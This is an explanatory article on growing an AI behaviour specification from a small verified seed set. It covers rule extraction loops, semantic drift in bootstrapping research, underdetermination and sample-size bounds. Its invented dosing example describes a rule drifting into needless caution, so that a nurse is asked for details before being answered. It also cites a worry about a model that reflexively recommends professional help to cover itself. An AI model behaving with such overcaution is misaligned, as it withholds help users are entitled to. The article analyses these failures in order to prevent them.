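# Growing an AI specification from a small set of verified examples

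## What does it mean to grow a specification from verified examples?

An AI system's specification is the set of written rules and judged cases that define how the system should behave. Two public specifications are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. The Model Spec defines behavior mainly through rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec's examples as aids to interpretation, which are few and often use a hard prompt near a boundary.

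To grow a specification from verified examples, people first check a few dozen cases, and a person or a model extracts general rules from them. A person or a model then uses those rules to judge new cases, and the accepted results become material for the next extraction. After several passes, the rules and cases cover far more situations than anyone checked by hand. This coverage is the method's attraction, but it also creates a risk, because most of the finished specification rests on judgments that no person made.

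The process of growing a specification from verified examples has no agreed name. Researchers in human-computer interaction, preference learning, program synthesis, case-based reasoning and information extraction have each developed parts of it, mostly for other purposes.

### Why start from cases?

Nobody can list in advance everything that a widely used assistant will face. OpenAI draws an analogy with law, where a written constitution cannot anticipate every case, so a working system also needs rulings on particular ones. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) mostly favors cultivating the model's judgment over giving it rules, partly because rules often fail to anticipate situations. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five people who build applications on language models. All five described an endless cycle in which users turn up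 an unforeseen case and the team edits the instructions again.

A stronger version of this point is that the author's standards do not fully exist until the author looks at outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine industry practitioners use a tool that suggests grading criteria and asks for thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades. The participants needed criteria in order to grade, but grading changed their criteria, and some went back to alter earlier grades. The paper concludes that nobody can completely fix the criteria before judging outputs. Nine people doing one task is weak evidence for such a general claim, though later tool builders have adopted the same premise. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for steering model-made scores, also derives criteria from cases, but adds that scoring requires combining those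 criteria into rules that account for every input.

Judging a single case, by contrast, is easy. A pharmacist who sees a question and a reply can usually tell whether the reply is acceptable without first writing a theory of dosing advice. But the verdict doesn't include the reason for it. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of preference data in general, where each record holds a choice but leaves the rationale implicit. Extraction is an attempt to recover the rationale afterwards, but several rationales may fit the same choices.

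One remedy is to ask for the reason immediately. In Lee and Kahng's system, a user who marks a response as incorrect also gives a short rationale, then labels a few similar cases to check whether the rationale holds there too. In a test with simulated users, one cycle raised accuracy on 20 held-out comments from 0.403 to 0.502, compared with 0.428 for a version without either step. Because that version dropped both steps, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the rationale.

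### The parts, in an invented example

Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers questions about medicine doses. (The company, the assistant and all the figures about them are invented.) A pharmacist has written down 40 situations and checked the right response to each. Four of them:

- An adult asks for the standard dose of a common painkiller. The assistant should answer.
- A parent asks for a child's dose and does not give the child's weight. The assistant should ask for it.
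- A parent asks for a child's dose and gives the weight. The assistant should answer.
- A nurse asks for the usual dose of an antibiotic for an adult patient. The assistant should answer.

Each of these is a case, which is a situation put to an AI system, with a judgment on which response is right or better. Each is also a verified example, because a responsible person has checked the judgment. Together, the 40 examples form the seed set. A rule is a general statement extracted from cases. The rule the pharmacist has in mind but has not written down is "ask for the weight before giving a child's dose".

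The work divides into three jobs. An extractor proposes rules from cases, an executor applies the rules to a case and returns a decision, and a verifier accepts or rejects proposed rules and cases. A person or a model can do any of these jobs, and a fixed test can also serve as the verifier. Giving all three jobs to the same model is convenient, but one misreading can then pass through every stage without being caught.

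### One round, step by step

A round begins with extraction. The extractor receives some or all of the 40 cases and proposes candidate rules, such as "ask for the weight before giving a dose", "answer professionals directly" and "ask for the weight before giving a child's dose".

The executor then tests each candidate by applying it to the seed set, where people already know the answers, and comparing its decisions with the pharmacist's. Clifford and colleagues define a rule's coverage as the share of cases to which it applies, and its accuracy as the share of those cases that it decides correctly. Suppose that 16 of the 40 cases concern children, 10 without a weight and 6 with one, and that the other 24 concern adults, for whom the right response is to answer. The intended rule then has a coverage of 16 in 40 and an accuracy of 100%. "Ask for the weight before giving a dose" applies to all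 40 cases and fails on the 24 adult ones.

A failed candidate rule can be revised instead of discarded. The refinement procedure that Clifford and colleagues study drops rules with very low coverage or accuracy on a labelled sample early. It sends middling rules back to the model to be rewritten, along with a few cases where each rule succeeded and a few where it failed. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with formal logic instead of prose. It refines safety rules for software agents by collecting the false alarms and the misses, working out which features separate them, and proposing edits. For example, a rule that blocks every destructive file operation might gain an exception for temporary files. It keeps an edit only if the score on the labelled sessions improves, and it stops when no edit improves the score. On 291 recorded sessions from two domains, the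 process settled within four or five iterations. The same kind of edit would add the words "a child's" to the over-broad dosing rule.

The next step is to apply the surviving rules to new cases. To generate cases, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, started with 33 questions of the kind people ask an AI system when they want legal advice, and asked 20 legal experts which details would change the appropriate reply. A language model then varied those details one at a time. For instance, it turned a question from the owner of a mobile game company into three versions, in which the firm's advertisers collect no user data, collect it separately, or collect it and share it. For the dosing assistant, useful variations might be a parent who gives the child's age but no weight, or a 17-year-old who weighs as much as an adult. The executor decides each case under the current rules,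 even when they don't settle it.

The verifier then accepts or rejects the results. Feng and colleagues propose having crowd workers rate how appropriate and how harmful several types of response are, including asking a follow-up question. In Lee and Kahng's approach, a model provisionally judges the new responses after each change to the instructions, based on the user's earlier labels, and the user can override its verdicts. One of their participants liked the help but worried that some users "might give up on thinking for themselves".

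Finally, the accepted rules and cases join the pool and the next round starts. From then on, the extractor works from the executor's judgments as well as the pharmacist's, and the two look alike unless someone records the source of each judgment.

Lee and Kahng's system comes closest to the full loop. It finds failures, obtains reasons, probes neighbouring cases, revises the instructions and reruns them on a growing test set. Sixteen students each wrote moderation instructions with it and with a plain editor. Measured against each student's own labels, the resulting models had an F1 score of 0.69 with the system and 0.56 with the editor. F1 combines precision (how many flags are right) with recall (how many of the problem cases get a flag). In a separate simulation of eight successive cycles, accuracy rose from 0.408 to 0.517 after the first, then more slowly to 0.591 at the seventh, where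 it levelled off with about two in five comments still misclassified. The simulated users followed fixed if-then policies, so they verified examples far more consistently than most developers will.

Papers use different names for these jobs. Clifford and colleagues call the extractor a discoverer and split the executor's job between an annotator, which applies each rule separately, and an executor, which combines the votes. The "rule verifier" in *AutoRule* (2025), a method that turns extracted rules into training rewards, does an executor's job. It checks whether a response complies with a rule but doesn't test whether the rule itself is good.

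### What grows

In AutoSpec only the rules change, and the labels come from people. *Case Repositories* mainly grows a collection of cases, which later serve as precedents. Its 33 seeds begin as questions without judgments, so they are not yet verified examples. Lee and Kahng's users grow the rules and the cases at the same time.

Training data made from the rules and cases can grow as well. Anthropic writes that its constitution has to work both as a statement of ideals and as a useful artifact for training, and The Decoder reports that the company uses the document to create synthetic training data. A bad rule then matters more, because a habit that a model has learned from thousands of generated conversations is harder to find and remove than a sentence in a document. The habit may also affect how the model behaves more broadly. Askell and colleagues consider training Claude always to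 recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even where this does not serve the person. They fear the model would learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

### How the dosing rule comes loose

The dosing assistant can go wrong without any obvious failure. In the first round, the extractor finds the intended rule. One of the new cases is an adult who asks about a painkiller and mentions kidney disease. The executor decides, by analogy with the child's missing weight, that the assistant should ask for more detail. A pharmacist might well approve. Many similar cases follow, because the generator makes new cases by varying which details are missing.

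In the second round, the extractor receives all these "ask" judgments and writes "ask for any missing detail that could change the dose". In the third, it merges its rules, an ordinary step in such pipelines (AutoRule has a prompt for it). A merged rule can easily be broader than the originals, and here it becomes "ask for more information before giving any dose". The executor applies this rule to the nurse, so the assistant asks her for more information when it should simply have answered.

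The test on the seed set would catch this if someone still ran it separately, because the loosened rule matches the pharmacist on only 10 of the 40 seed cases, the ones where a parent left out the weight. But suppose the pool has grown to 400 cases and the executor has decided "ask" in 340 of the 360 new ones. The rule then agrees with 350 of the 400 judgments, or 87.5%, and a verifier that checks only agreement across the whole pool will pass it.

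Three things have gone wrong here, and they need different repairs. The judgment on the nurse, taken alone, is one wrong item. If it had come from a one-off misreading under a sound rule, someone could delete it without losing anything else.

Errors start to accumulate when a wrong item helps produce others. Suppose the nurse's case enters the pool as a precedent and the extractor derives from it the rule "ask health professionals for the patient's details too". The executor then delays helping a midwife, a paramedic and a hospital doctor by asking for these details. The verifier approves all three responses, and the share of wrong items in the pool rises. Deleting the nurse's case no longer helps much, because the later cases and the new rule now support each other.

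Semantic drift is a gradual change in what a rule covers, away from what the seed set showed. The term comes from information extraction, where programs grew long word lists from a few seed words. Murphy and Curran, in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*, describe how the meaning of the extracted terms quickly moves away from the seeds. In the dosing rule, "the weight" has widened to any information at all, and "a child's dose" to every dose.

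Drift and accumulation often occur together, as they do here, but either can occur alone. If the executor once treats a weight in pounds as kilograms, and the generator writes fifty variations on that case, the pool fills with wrong doses even though the rule's meaning hasn't changed. Conversely, the rule might come to cover adults who take a drug dosed by body weight. That counts as drift because the seed set had no such case, but the pharmacist might welcome it. Distance from the seed set is a reason to check again, but it doesn't by itself prove a mistake.

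People's standards also change, which complicates the comparison. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. If the pharmacist reads fifty transcripts and decides that nurses should, after all, state the patient's kidney function, then her old judgment on the nurse is out of date and the rule should change to match her new standard. The edit might look identical to the one the loop produced unaided, and the text of the rule will not show that a responsible person decided on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term meta-evaluation drift for chains of model judges that become consistent with each other while moving away from human judgment. In the dosing example, the extractor, executor and verifier would all agree that the nurse must supply more information, and only the pharmacist's original verdict would differ.

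## What is semantic drift, and how was it first contained?

The dosing rule widened because each round treated the previous round's output as evidence. Researchers ran into the same failure in the 1990s in information extraction, the task of finding particular kinds of facts in text, such as company names or the places where attacks happened. An extraction program needs a long list of names and a set of phrases that tend to surround them. Compiling both by hand is slow, so researchers tried to grow them from a few words.

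Bootstrapping starts with a few seed names supplied by a person, such as France, Kenya and Peru. The program searches a large body of text for phrases containing those names, such as "the embassy in X", and picks the phrase that fits them best. It adds every other name it finds in that phrase to the list, then uses the longer list to pick the next phrase. The method also works for pairs. Given a few authors and the titles of their books, a program can learn how web pages lay out such pairs and then collect more.

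A name here corresponds to a case in a specification, and a phrase pattern corresponds to a rule. Anyone can check whether Peru is the name of a country, so researchers could count the errors in each round.

### How a correct name can spoil a list

In *Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping* (1999), Riloff and Jones scored each pattern as (F/N) × log₂F, where N is the number of different names the pattern finds and F is the number of those already on the list. The fraction F/N estimates the pattern's precision, and the logarithm favors patterns that find many known names. The program takes the highest-scoring pattern, adds all its names to the list, and rescores the remaining patterns.

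Here is an invented run with the three seed countries:

| Round | Best pattern | F of N | Score | Names added | Countries on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "the embassy in X" | 3 of 6 | 0.79 | Brazil, Jordan, Chad | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | "my cousin X" | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | Emma, Liam | 6 of 8 |
| 3 | "X laughed" | 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 4 more first names | 6 of 12 |
| 4 | "X's birthday" | 8 of 24 | 1.00 | 16 more first names | 6 of 28 |

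Every name on the list after round 1 is correct, but Jordan and Chad are also first names. The program stores only the word, without the sense it had in the sentence about an embassy, so it accepts the pattern "my cousin X" in round 2. A good pattern, "exports from X", matches France, Kenya and three new countries, but it scores 0.40 and narrowly misses selection. It can't be selected in later rounds because each batch of first names raises the scores of other patterns that find first names.

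If an editor deletes Emma and Liam after round 2, the score for "X laughed" drops to 0.25 and "exports from X" ranks first in the next round. Deleting the same two names after round 4 has almost no effect because twenty other first names remain on the list.

A real run went wrong in a similar way. Riloff and Jones gave their program 1,500 news articles about terrorism, mostly from Latin America, and ten seed words for locations, among them "Bolivia", "city" and "region". The fifth pattern it chose was "shot in X". Five of the twelve phrases this pattern found counted as known locations, which gave it a score of 0.97. The program therefore added the other phrases, including "head", "back" and "left side". One of the five known locations was Soyapango, a real place that the program had added two rounds earlier. Without it, the pattern would have scored 0.67, so a correct addition helped lead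 the program to choose a bad pattern.

### How precision fell over fifty rounds

To slow this down, Riloff and Jones put the loop inside a second one. The inner loop usually runs until it has ten patterns that each found something new, but it stops early if the best remaining score is below 0.7. The outer loop then keeps only the five names found by the largest number of patterns. It discards everything else, including all the patterns, and restarts the inner loop with the seeds and the names it has kept. A phrase like "left side", which perhaps only "shot in X" would find, is unlikely to be among the five.

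They ran the outer loop for fifty rounds on the terrorism articles and on 4,160 corporate web pages, and judged every added entry by hand. The middle columns below give the percentage of all entries so far that were correct. The last column, calculated from their counts, covers only entries added in rounds 41 to 50.

| Category | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 30 | Round 40 | Round 50 | Rounds 41–50 alone |
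|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations (web) | 92 | 88 | 86 | 82 | 76 | 56 |
| Locations (terrorism) | 64 | 66 | 67 | 64 | 63 | 62 |
| Weapons (terrorism) | 70 | 72 | 59 | 52 | 51 | 46 |
| Companies (web) | 78 | 80 | 64 | 53 | 46 | 21 |
| Job titles (web) | 71 | 78 | 66 | 56 | 46 | 12 |

Overall accuracy understates the decline, because correct early entries keep it high long after the new additions get worse. At round 50 the list of job titles was still 46% correct, but only 6 of the last 50 additions (12%) were job titles. The accuracy of the newest additions is therefore a better guide to when to stop.

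Some of the fall may come from running out of correct entries. A program that always adds five entries a round will add wrong ones once it has found most of the real job titles. This explanation works less well for companies, since Riloff and Jones suspected that many more company names remained to be found. Even so, the result for weapons improved on two earlier methods, which had reached 17% and 36% on lists of similar length.

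The source text can also shift a category even when no single pattern is bad. The list of vehicles that Riloff and Jones grew from the terrorism articles looked much like their list of weapons. The articles mention vehicles largely as car bombs and fighter planes, so the two categories occur in the same phrases there. A specification grown from an unusual set of generated cases could shift in the same way.

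### Why the seeds lose their influence

Running the loop for longer makes the seeds matter less. To see why, suppose the program gives each name a score instead of just listing it. In every round, a pattern's score is the sum of the scores of the names it matches, and each name's new score is the sum of the scores of the patterns that match it.

In a small invented network, "the embassy in X" matches France, Kenya and Jordan. "My cousin X" and "X laughed" both match Jordan, Emma, Liam and Priya. France and Kenya are the seeds and start with a score of 1, while everything else starts at 0.

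| Round | France | Jordan | Emma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 22 | 66 | 44 |
| 4 | 110 | 506 | 396 |

By round 3, Emma outranks a seed. If the process continues, Emma's score settles at about 5.4 times that of France. The ratio would settle at the same value if the seeds had been Emma and Liam. After enough rounds, the ranking reflects which names have the most connections, whatever the seeds were.

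Let M be a table with a row for each name, a column for each pattern, and a 1 wherever the two match. If s holds the starting scores, the scores after n rounds are (MMᵀ)ⁿs. As long as a chain of shared patterns connects all the names, the proportions between the scores approach those of the leading eigenvector of MMᵀ. These limiting proportions depend only on M, and another round leaves them unchanged. The seeds affect how quickly the scores approach them.

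Real programs don't follow this arithmetic exactly. They choose a few patterns at a time, stop after a set number of rounds, and usually penalize patterns that match many names. But the tendency remains, because one ambiguous name is enough to connect a small category to a large one.

The simplest fix is to start every round from the seed scores and add only a small share of what arrives through the patterns. With a share of 5%, the network above settles with France at 1.12, Jordan at 0.14 and Emma at 0.02. However, this also lowers the scores of correct names that are far from the seeds. A country that the program can reach only through Jordan would score about as low as Emma, so the list stays accurate partly because it includes fewer names.

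### Stricter scores and second thoughts

The defences that researchers tried against drift all give up some coverage, though they give it up in different places.

The most obvious remedy is a stricter pattern score, but Riloff and Jones deliberately avoided making theirs too strict. Their example is "kidnapped in X", which finds dates ("kidnapped in January") as well as places. If it found 16 known places and 16 dates, it would score 2.0, while a pattern that found only three places and made no errors would score 1.58. They accepted the dates because a program without the kidnapping pattern would miss many locations. After fifty rounds, the pattern was among the top twenty for terrorism locations. Requiring 90% precision would exclude the dates but also lose those places.

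A more predictable drawback of keeping five entries a round is that fifty rounds can produce at most 250 entries, no matter how many good ones the inner loop discarded.

Another approach lets the program take back labels it accepted earlier. In *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, Yarowsky worked on words with two meanings, such as "plant", which appeared 7,538 times in his corpus. He labelled the uses near "life" as living things and those near "manufacturing" as factories, which covered about 2% of the total. From these the program learned which other nearby words indicated each meaning. It then labelled the uses it was confident about, learned from the larger set, and repeated the process.

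No label was permanent. A sentence kept its label only while the program's confidence in it stayed above a threshold. If later examples weakened the clue behind the label, the sentence went back to the unlabelled pool and could receive the other label next time. Even the seed words could lose their rank, and in the final ranking of clues for "plant", the two original seeds no longer held the top places.

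This works when a mistake depends on one weak clue and other evidence contradicts it. Yarowsky reported that the program usually corrected misclassified sentences, but that some strong clues became firmly associated with the wrong category. He tried to correct these associations by widening the stretch of text from which the program took its clues and by randomly varying the threshold.

He also used evidence from outside the loop, namely that a word nearly always keeps one meaning within a document. In a set of 37,232 hand-labelled examples, words that occurred more than once in a document did so 99.8% of the time. The program could therefore correct an odd label by looking at the rest of the document. When the program started from dictionary definitions, making this check in every round raised its average accuracy over twelve words from 94.8% to 96.5%. A version trained on hand-labelled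 examples, without the check, reached 96.1%. The check also has limited coverage, because in about half of the examples the word occurred only once in its document.

Yarowsky's accuracy looks far better than Riloff and Jones's, but his task was less prone to drift. Each use of "plant" had to be one of two known meanings, so evidence for one counted against the other. A program that grows a single list of job titles has no comparable evidence that a phrase belongs elsewhere.

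### Growing rival categories together

Murphy and Curran supplied this missing competition with mutual exclusion bootstrapping, a method developed with Bernhard Scholz. The program grows many categories in parallel, and no name or pattern may belong to more than one. If the program selects the same item for two categories in the same round, it discards the item. Once an item is in one category, the program can't add it to another.

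In the invented example with countries, a second list for first names, seeded with Emma and Liam, would have prevented the drift. In round 1, the program assigns "the embassy in X" to countries and "my cousin X" to first names, so it can never use "my cousin X" to find countries. Jordan and Chad now occur in patterns from both categories, so the program discards them and adds only Brazil to the list. It therefore loses two of the three countries that the round had found.

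Murphy and Curran acknowledge that the assumption behind the method is false, since "French", for example, is both a nationality and a language. They also point out that the rule rejects many good patterns that reliably pick out one meaning, because the names in them have several. Their word sequences came from a trillion words of web text, so enough patterns remained, but on a small collection the losses can be a problem.

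The method also depends on having the right competing categories. "Stop classes" are extra categories added for known kinds of drift, only to attract the items that would otherwise leak into the target categories. Over ten runs with the categories in random order, stop classes raised average accuracy on the top 50 names per category from 69% to 75%.

The method's accuracy varied widely by category. Murphy and Curran grew 25 categories of common nouns from five hand-picked seeds each. Of the top 50 words, 92% were correct for animals and 96% for food, but only 12% for cognition and 24% for feelings. They attributed this partly to concrete categories having more consistent surroundings in text. The average was 44%. It fell to 22% when the program used the five most frequent words as seeds, since frequent words on the web often have a web meaning ("thumbnail" came out as a common body part).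 Using more seeds offset some of this problem, raising the average to 52% with 20 per category and 59% with 100.

Later work extended the idea from separate categories to the relations between them, an approach known as coupling. If "is the capital of" takes a city and a country, the program rejects a proposed pair with Emma as the country, even if the pattern that found it scores well. A person has to write these constraints, and the program may also reject a correct pair because it has not yet recognized the city or the country. A developer can also supply trusted patterns along with the trusted names and grow both sets together, so that each limits the other. This makes it harder for one stray name to bring in a bad pattern, but it favors facts that people express in familiar ways.

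### What carries over to behavioral rules

The same feedback occurs in specifications. "X laughed" scored well because the list already contained Emma and Liam, just as the loosened dosing rule scored well on a pool that the executor had mostly filled. The calculation is the same for names and judgments, so withdrawing accepted items and checking the newest additions separately should help with specifications too.

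Mutual exclusion is harder to transfer. Suppose the company grows two categories of response, "answer" and "ask for more information", and discards any rule that matches verified cases of both. It would correctly discard "ask for more information before giving any dose", which also covers adults whom the assistant should simply answer. But it would also discard the feature "the user asks about a child", which is reliable only when the weight is also missing. An extractor that builds its rules one condition at a time would therefore discard the intended rule before completing it.

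Rules can also conflict when both are right. If a nurse asks for a child's dose without giving the weight, both "answer professionals directly" and "ask for the weight before giving a child's dose" apply. When building lists of names, a name claimed by two categories is suspect. But discarding the nurse's question would remove the case someone needs to decide which rule takes priority in the specification.

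Even a list of names that a person has checked can produce errors, because what a name refers to depends on context. Riloff and Jones removed the wrong entries from their list of locations by hand and then applied it to 233 new web pages. The list found 51% of the locations, compared with 11% for the seeds alone, but precision fell from 98% to 77%. Behavioral rules depend on context much more than place names do, and a category such as "needlessly cautious replies" seems closer to the category "cognition" than to "animals".

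Checking also takes more work. Riloff and Jones estimated that a person could remove the mistakes from a grown word list in a few minutes, but a pharmacist reviewing 360 new dosing judgments would have to read every question and think about the patient.

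## How much can a few examples settle?

Many different rules fit any finite set of examples, and those rules can disagree about cases outside it. Philosophers call this underdetermination. It means that a pharmacist who has no time to read 360 new judgments can't determine the rules from the examples she has already checked alone.

At least three rules fit the pharmacist's four dosing cases:

- The child rule: if the patient is a child and the weight is missing, ask for it.
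- The parent rule: if a parent asks for a child's dose without giving the weight, ask for it.
- The wording rule: ask for the weight unless the user has given it or has asked for the "standard" or "usual" dose.

Otherwise, the assistant answers. The pharmacist meant the child rule. The wording rule also fits because both questions about adults happened to contain one of those words. Her other 36 examples would probably eliminate the wording rule, but they would not eliminate the parent rule, because a parent was asking in all ten seed cases with a child and no weight. Under the parent rule, a babysitter or a nurse would get a child's dose without being asked the child's weight.

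The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example of this problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains in detail. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman defined a new word, "grue", that applies to green things examined before a certain future date and to blue things not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". But the two statements predict different colors for an emerald first examined after that date.

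The date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make the word more artificial than "green", because which definition needs a date depends on which words a language treats as basic. If a language started with "grue" and "bleen" (the same definition with green and blue swapped), the definition of "green" would have to mention the date instead. Goodman concluded that neither the evidence nor the grammar favors "green". He argued that people should prefer "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that they have used it in many past generalizations.

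Entrenchment probably counts against the wording rule, but it doesn't help with the parent rule, since "parent" and "child" are both familiar words. When two conflicting generalizations fit the evidence equally well and neither uses better-entrenched words, Goodman's definitions don't justify extending either one to new cases, so someone has to look at another case to decide between them.

### How many examples a guarantee takes

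Learning theorists work on a more modest question. If a rule fits every example, how often could it still be wrong on new cases?

To answer it, give each possible rule h a weight P(h) before looking at the examples, so that all the weights add up to at most 1. These weights are called the prior. Suppose there are m examples, drawn independently from the same source as the future cases, and let d be the chance of failure that we are willing to accept. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, every rule h that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most

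(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / m

This is an Occam bound. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of cases fits one random example with probability 1 − ε. It fits m independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Setting e^(−εm) equal to P(h) × d and solving for ε gives the formula for each rule's error limit. A rule that exceeds its limit therefore fits all m examples with probability at most P(h) × d. These probabilities add up to at most d across all rules, so the chance that any such rule fits all the examples is also at most d. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) states a slightly tighter version that also covers rules that get some examples wrong.

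Suppose we want an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. For a rule with a prior weight of 1/100, ln(1/P(h)) is about 4.6 and ln(1/d) is about 3.0, so the guarantee requires 7.6/0.05, or about 152 examples. If the extractor could instead write any 50-word text from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with equal weight on each of the 10^150 possible texts, the guarantee would require about 7,000 examples. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes equal weights as dividing a confidence budget evenly among the hypotheses, so each text here gets 1/10^150 of the budget.

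| Prior weight of the rule | Examples needed for 5% error | Error limit after 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a single rule, fixed in advance) | 60 | 7.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 152 | 19% |
| 1 in a million | 336 | 42% |
| 1 in 10^150 | about 7,000 | no guarantee |

Even if the pharmacist had written down one rule before collecting any examples, 40 would be too few to guarantee 5%.

How much a few examples can settle depends on the weight the extractor gives in advance to the rule that fits them, rather than on the number of possible rules in itself. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) makes the same point about large neural networks, whose generalization guarantees depend on which hypotheses are likely and not simply on how many there are. A small seed set is therefore enough only if the extractor already favors the right rule.

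Language models favor some rules over others. Given the four dosing cases, a model would probably propose a rule about children's weight long before one about the word "usual". Researchers have extracted rubrics from as few as 70 pairs of responses, and the model probably supplied much of the content. This bias helps when a company wants what most pharmacists want. If the company's policy departs from common practice, the right rule starts with a very low prior probability, and the model will usually choose a familiar but wrong rule that fits the examples. McAllester (2003) emphasizes in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* that PAC-Bayesian guarantees hold whether or not the prior is accurate, but are poor when the rules with high prior probability fit the examples badly.

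The figure of 7,000 is pessimistic. Most of the 10^150 texts are gibberish, and many of the rest are paraphrases whose weights we could add together. The bound also gives a number of examples that is sufficient for a guarantee, so an extractor may well find the right rule from ten, but we couldn't know from those ten that it had.

The formula is optimistic, however, in assuming that the rule fits every example. For rules that make some mistakes, McAllester's version adds √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / 2m) to the error rate on the examples. For a rule with a weight of 1/100, reducing that margin to 5 percentage points takes about 1,520 examples, ten times as many as for a rule that fits them all.

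A more basic problem is that the pharmacist chose her 40 cases because they seemed instructive, not at random. Sixteen of them concern children, which may be a far higher share than in real use. The proof multiplies the chances of fitting each example, which is valid only if the examples are drawn independently, so the guarantee may not apply at all to hand-picked seeds.

A rule can do well on random examples and still fail on rare cases that matter, because the error rate is an average over real use. If one real question in a hundred comes from a parent who leaves out the weight, a rule that always answers is wrong only 1% of the time. That rule has about a one in five chance of fitting 152 random examples perfectly, even though it fails in exactly the cases the pharmacist was worried about. She therefore has a good reason to pick examples by hand, as long as she includes those cases.

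### How well people choose examples

*Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?* (Hocquette, Langer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. Its 39 participants, 25 with a background in computer science and 14 without, read descriptions of six simple operations on lists of numbers, such as finding the last element or checking whether the list is in ascending order. For each operation, they wrote up to ten examples that they thought would teach it to a computer.

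Five program synthesis systems, which look for a program that reproduces the given examples, then learned from each person's examples without seeing the description. The researchers recorded only the best system's accuracy on 2,000 test examples, where guessing would score 50%. For comparison, they used randomly generated lists and a "gold standard" set of examples from a postgraduate researcher who knew how the systems worked.

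The expert's examples led to 100% accuracy on all six operations. For participants without a computer science background, average accuracy ranged from 85% for checking the order of a list to 100% for finding its length. For participants with that background, it ranged from 66% for removing the first k elements to 95% for adding a number at the end. Most of the differences between the two groups could be due to chance. With only two examples, both groups' examples led to lower accuracy than randomly generated lists did.

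The paper concludes that human examples are "typically insufficient" for learning an accurate program. That seems fair for checking the order of a list, where only 3 of the 39 participants gave examples that led to a perfect program, but too strong for the easier operations. Most sets of examples scored either 100% or 50%, so an average of 95% implies that most people succeeded.

Some participants misunderstood the task, for example by keeping the first k elements instead of removing them, but leaving out the faulty examples barely changed most of the averages. A bigger problem was that the correct examples were too similar. One person taught ascending order with three ordered lists that began with 0 or 1 and one unordered list that began with 3. From these, a system produced the rule that a list is in order if its first number is less than 2, the same kind of mistake as the wording rule.

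Giving more examples didn't solve this. To teach "find the largest number", the expert used three lists, with 0, 12 and 14 elements. The participants gave nearly seven lists on average, most of them with fewer than seven elements.

The operation "return the last element" shows how examples and prior preferences work together. One participant gave two lists of four numbers, and a system learned to return the fourth element, which was simpler to express in its programming language than "last". The expert gave a single list of six numbers. "Return the sixth element" also fits that list, but "last" is simpler to express, so a system that favors simple programs chose correctly. The expert could teach the operation with one example only because they knew the system favored simple programs.

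The participants received no feedback, and the only language model among the five systems was a small one from 2024. A stronger model would probably recognize ascending order from a few lists because the idea is common. The result seems more relevant to a company's own policy, which is unfamiliar to the model.

### Letting the learner ask

A learner can ask about the cases it needs instead of relying on a person to think of informative examples. *Synthesis with Abstract Examples*, by Drachsler-Cohen, Shoham and Yahav, distinguishes two kinds of question. In a membership question, the learner asks for the right output on one input, such as "what should the assistant do if a grandparent asks?" In a validation question, it asks whether a whole program or rule is correct and, if not, for a counterexample.

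Counterexample-guided synthesis relies on validation questions. The system proposes a program that fits the examples so far, and an automatic verifier searches for an input on which the program breaks a formal specification. Any such input becomes a new example, and the system tries again. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, the program is correct on all inputs. But the verifier needs a complete specification, which a company growing one from 40 examples doesn't have.

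The pharmacist could try to answer validation questions herself, but people easily miss what is wrong with a general rule. Drachsler-Cohen and colleagues describe an Excel user who types greetings such as "Hi Diane" until Excel's Flash Fill completes the rest. It has learned to write "H" followed by the second letter of each person's name, which produces "Hi" for Diane but the wrong greeting for most other people. The user could easily overlook the mistake in a long list.

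Their remedy is to show the user a pattern that covers many inputs at once, which she can accept or refute with a counterexample. When the accepted patterns cover every possible input, the program is correct. This works well for text manipulation, where users would see three patterns on average before rejecting a wrong program. A pattern for dosing might be "answer any question from an adult about their own dose". The pharmacist might accept it without thinking of patients with kidney disease, so the specification could still be wrong for them.

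Membership questions are easier to answer, and choosing them well can greatly reduce the number needed. If each question split the remaining rules into two halves of equal weight, about 7 correct answers would single out a rule with a prior weight of 1/100, and about 500 would single out one of the 10^150 texts, ignoring paraphrases. Real questions rarely split the rules so evenly. If each wrong rule differs from the right one only on a different unusual case, each question may eliminate only one rule.

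*L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) used this approach to learn rules for a robot on a grid. The robot had to avoid lava and reach a charging tile, drying off first if it got wet. The program finds two of the simplest rules that fit the examples so far and generates a sequence of tiles that one rule allows and the other forbids. It then asks a language model, given a description of the task, whether the sequence is acceptable, and adds the answer to the examples.

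When the model had to answer yes or no, its reasoning often expressed uncertainty, but it made up an answer anyway. Allowing it to answer "unsure" improved the results, because the program could ignore that reply and try another question. Using only sequences on which two surviving rules disagreed worked at least as well as a classic algorithm that also uses less relevant ones, perhaps because every unnecessary question is another chance for a wrong answer. This was one small task with one model, but the "unsure" option would be easy to add to a dosing assistant, where it could also flag cases for the pharmacist.

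### Choosing between rules by judging cases

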